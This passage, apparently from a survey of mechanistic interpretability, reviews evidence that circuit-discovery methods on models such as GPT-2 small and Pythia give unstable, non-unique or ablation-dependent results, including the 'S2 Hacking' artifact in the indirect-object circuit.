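| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the compiled circuits passed all three. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, the largest trained model in the comparison, failed every test.

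The equivalence test can mislead in both directions because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the data did not show a violation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests would miss a violation.

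The name and greater-than circuits did much better against random circuits, and both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. Ablating each of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model. This was no longer true of the docstring circuit when the random sets could include the circuit's own edges.

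On the name and greater-than tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* later reported the same pattern for attention heads on the name task when the replacement values came from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues therefore advise against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

The circuits failed minimality by a wide margin. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the name circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This supports the earlier suspicion that connecting whole groups of components had added many edges the model hardly uses to these reference circuits. It also means a search method can score lower for leaving out edges that make little difference.

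### Many circuits for one behaviour

If researchers can remove many edges without changing the score, several different circuits will fit the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such circuits in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR for two inputs. They ran every possible circuit with the network's other neurons and connections removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

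They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. XOR can be written in many equivalent forms, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

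The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, since a circuit with one extra, inactive connection can count as new. The test was also lenient because a circuit only had to give the right outputs. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had to hold under interventions on intermediate steps, and the count excluded redundant versions of the same match. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ from networks this small, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones must show why.

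They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a model's behaviour, but the choice between them matters for a claim about which algorithm the model runs. Preferring the smallest circuit wouldn't settle the choice, because a completely different explanation may need only one more neuron.

Different sets of edges can also be versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy tokens from earlier in a sequence. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times per condition in each model. The 75 resulting circuits looked specialised, with larger ones for rarer tokens.

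When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, they found no reliable evidence of specialisation. Edges selected for one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. They didn't look for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

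*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" only if two faithful circuits have little overlap, which excludes circuits that differ by a few unimportant edges.

### Variation across data samples and settings

A search on a real model returns one circuit, and researchers often don't check whether a slightly different dataset would have given another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this for EAP and its variants in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, published at ICML 2026. In GPT-2 small, they also patched every edge exactly on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of its EAP score often exceeded the mean.

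They then repeated the search on changed data and measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the model's. The table shows their results averaged over the five combinations of model and task for which they tried all three kinds of change. The three models are GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

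| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Generating a new dataset | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than rewriting them did. In GPT-2 small, overlap between circuits after resampling averaged 0.67 on the name task, but the search returned the same circuit every time on subject–verb agreement.

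Changing the search settings could have an even larger effect. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit with 28 edges. Another version, which combined scores differently and used different replacement values, found a circuit with 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet their errors were almost the same, at 19% and 20%.

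Some of this instability comes from comparing very small or inaccurate circuits. On the name task in the same model, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 6/8, or 0.75. That is below the minimum Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable, which is an average overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

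Overlap also weights all edges equally, so it can hide a stable core of edges. Across 330 greater-than circuits found in GPT-2 small under many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. The edge from MLP 10 to the output was in 91.5% of the circuits, which agrees with the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found by hand.

Better estimates can reduce part of the variation. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step:

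score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

Suppose there are two steps with gradients of 4 and 0, and the activation changes by 0 in the first step and by 1 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2, even though the activation changed only where the gradient was 0. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, which gives 0 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 0. Across resampled datasets, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Even a perfect estimate would still vary between prompts, because the exact scores do.

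### Prompts outside the original templates

The prompts used to find the name circuit all mention the indirect object once before the blank. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on prompts that mention it two or three times. In one prompt, "Mary was happy" comes just before John gives someone a drink. The published algorithm should fail on these prompts because both names appear more than once.

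| Mentions of the indirect object | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model got worse, as Wang and colleagues had found with similar prompts, but the circuit barely did. With three mentions, the circuit's score was 259%.

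The test itself caused this result. In the published circuit, the duplicate token heads receive information about a repeated name only at S2, the second "John", so researchers isolate the circuit by ablating the paths into those heads from every other token. This makes little difference on the original prompts, where John is the only repeated name. On the new prompts, Mary is also repeated, but the ablation removes the path through which the heads would detect the repetition. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal to suppress John and little or none to suppress Mary.

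Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking" and trace it through several heads. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". The circuit therefore scores high because the ablation removed information that would otherwise have interfered with it.

Path patching identified the same 26 heads in the circuits that the full model uses on the new prompts. Adding 10 edges from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's logit difference to 77% of the model's, and with three mentions, adding 20 edges brought it to 79%. The heads carried over to the new prompts, but the published edges and three-step algorithm did not. How the model chooses between two repeated names is still partly unexplained. The model does better when the indirect object comes first,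 and previous token head 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first.

Other studies disagree about how much a circuit changes with the wording of a prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of several tasks and found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between their highest-scoring edges. But *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the instructions changed a circuit about as much as using a different half of the data. Rewording an instruction may leave the rest of the prompt's structure intact, while a new template can change the sentence itself.

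The same head can also play the same role in response to different signals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for individual name prompts in GPT-2 small group by the order of the names. Name mover 9.9 appears in circuits for both orders, but the signals it responds to point in partly opposite directions.

Whether a model reuses a circuit in another setting can help predict whether it succeeds there. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) identified circuits for sums written in digits and then measured whether models used them on sums written in words. Models that did not use the digit circuit almost always failed, but using it did not guarantee success.

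### Whether stating the settings is enough

One response to these results is that a circuit claim is sound if it states the prompts, the ablation and the metric. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the task, so a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a best circuit. Researchers can ablate with zeros if they want the name circuit to include the parts that detect that a name comes next, or with averages over three-name prompts if they take that detection for granted. A commenter on their post argued that a clear enough question determines the right ablation, a point accepted in the reply. On this view, a circuit's conflicting scores are all correct because they measure different things.

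The compiled transformers support this view. ACDC had recovered two compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced edge values with zeros, but poorly when it used values from other inputs. In one of the circuits, an edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero destroys the information, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. ACDC had scored poorly because the search used one ablation and the check used another. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits using values from other inputs, ACDC and edge-based versions of two other methods recovered both perfectly.

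In trained models, stating the settings is not enough to support a claim about the mechanism. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) fixed the ablation and the metric and looked for the inputs on which each circuit differed most from its model. The name and docstring circuits failed to match their models even on ordinary prompts from the original tasks. An average score can therefore be accurate and fully documented but give little assurance about any one prompt.

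Wang and colleagues had documented their ablation, but S2 Hacking, an effect of that ablation, became visible only when others tried prompts with two repeated names. All 85 XOR circuits pass the same test under the same stated conditions, so passing it cannot show which one the network uses.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is easy to reduce. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its main experiments with averages instead of zeros, because zero is an arbitrary value for a component. Resampling the prompts and testing new templates take more work, but they provide checks that describing the settings does not. Without such checks, the name-task result supports the claim that 26 heads keep 87% of the average logit difference on 15 templates when averages from three-name prompts replace the other heads' outputs, but it does not establish that GPT-2 small generally uses the published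 algorithm to identify indirect objects.
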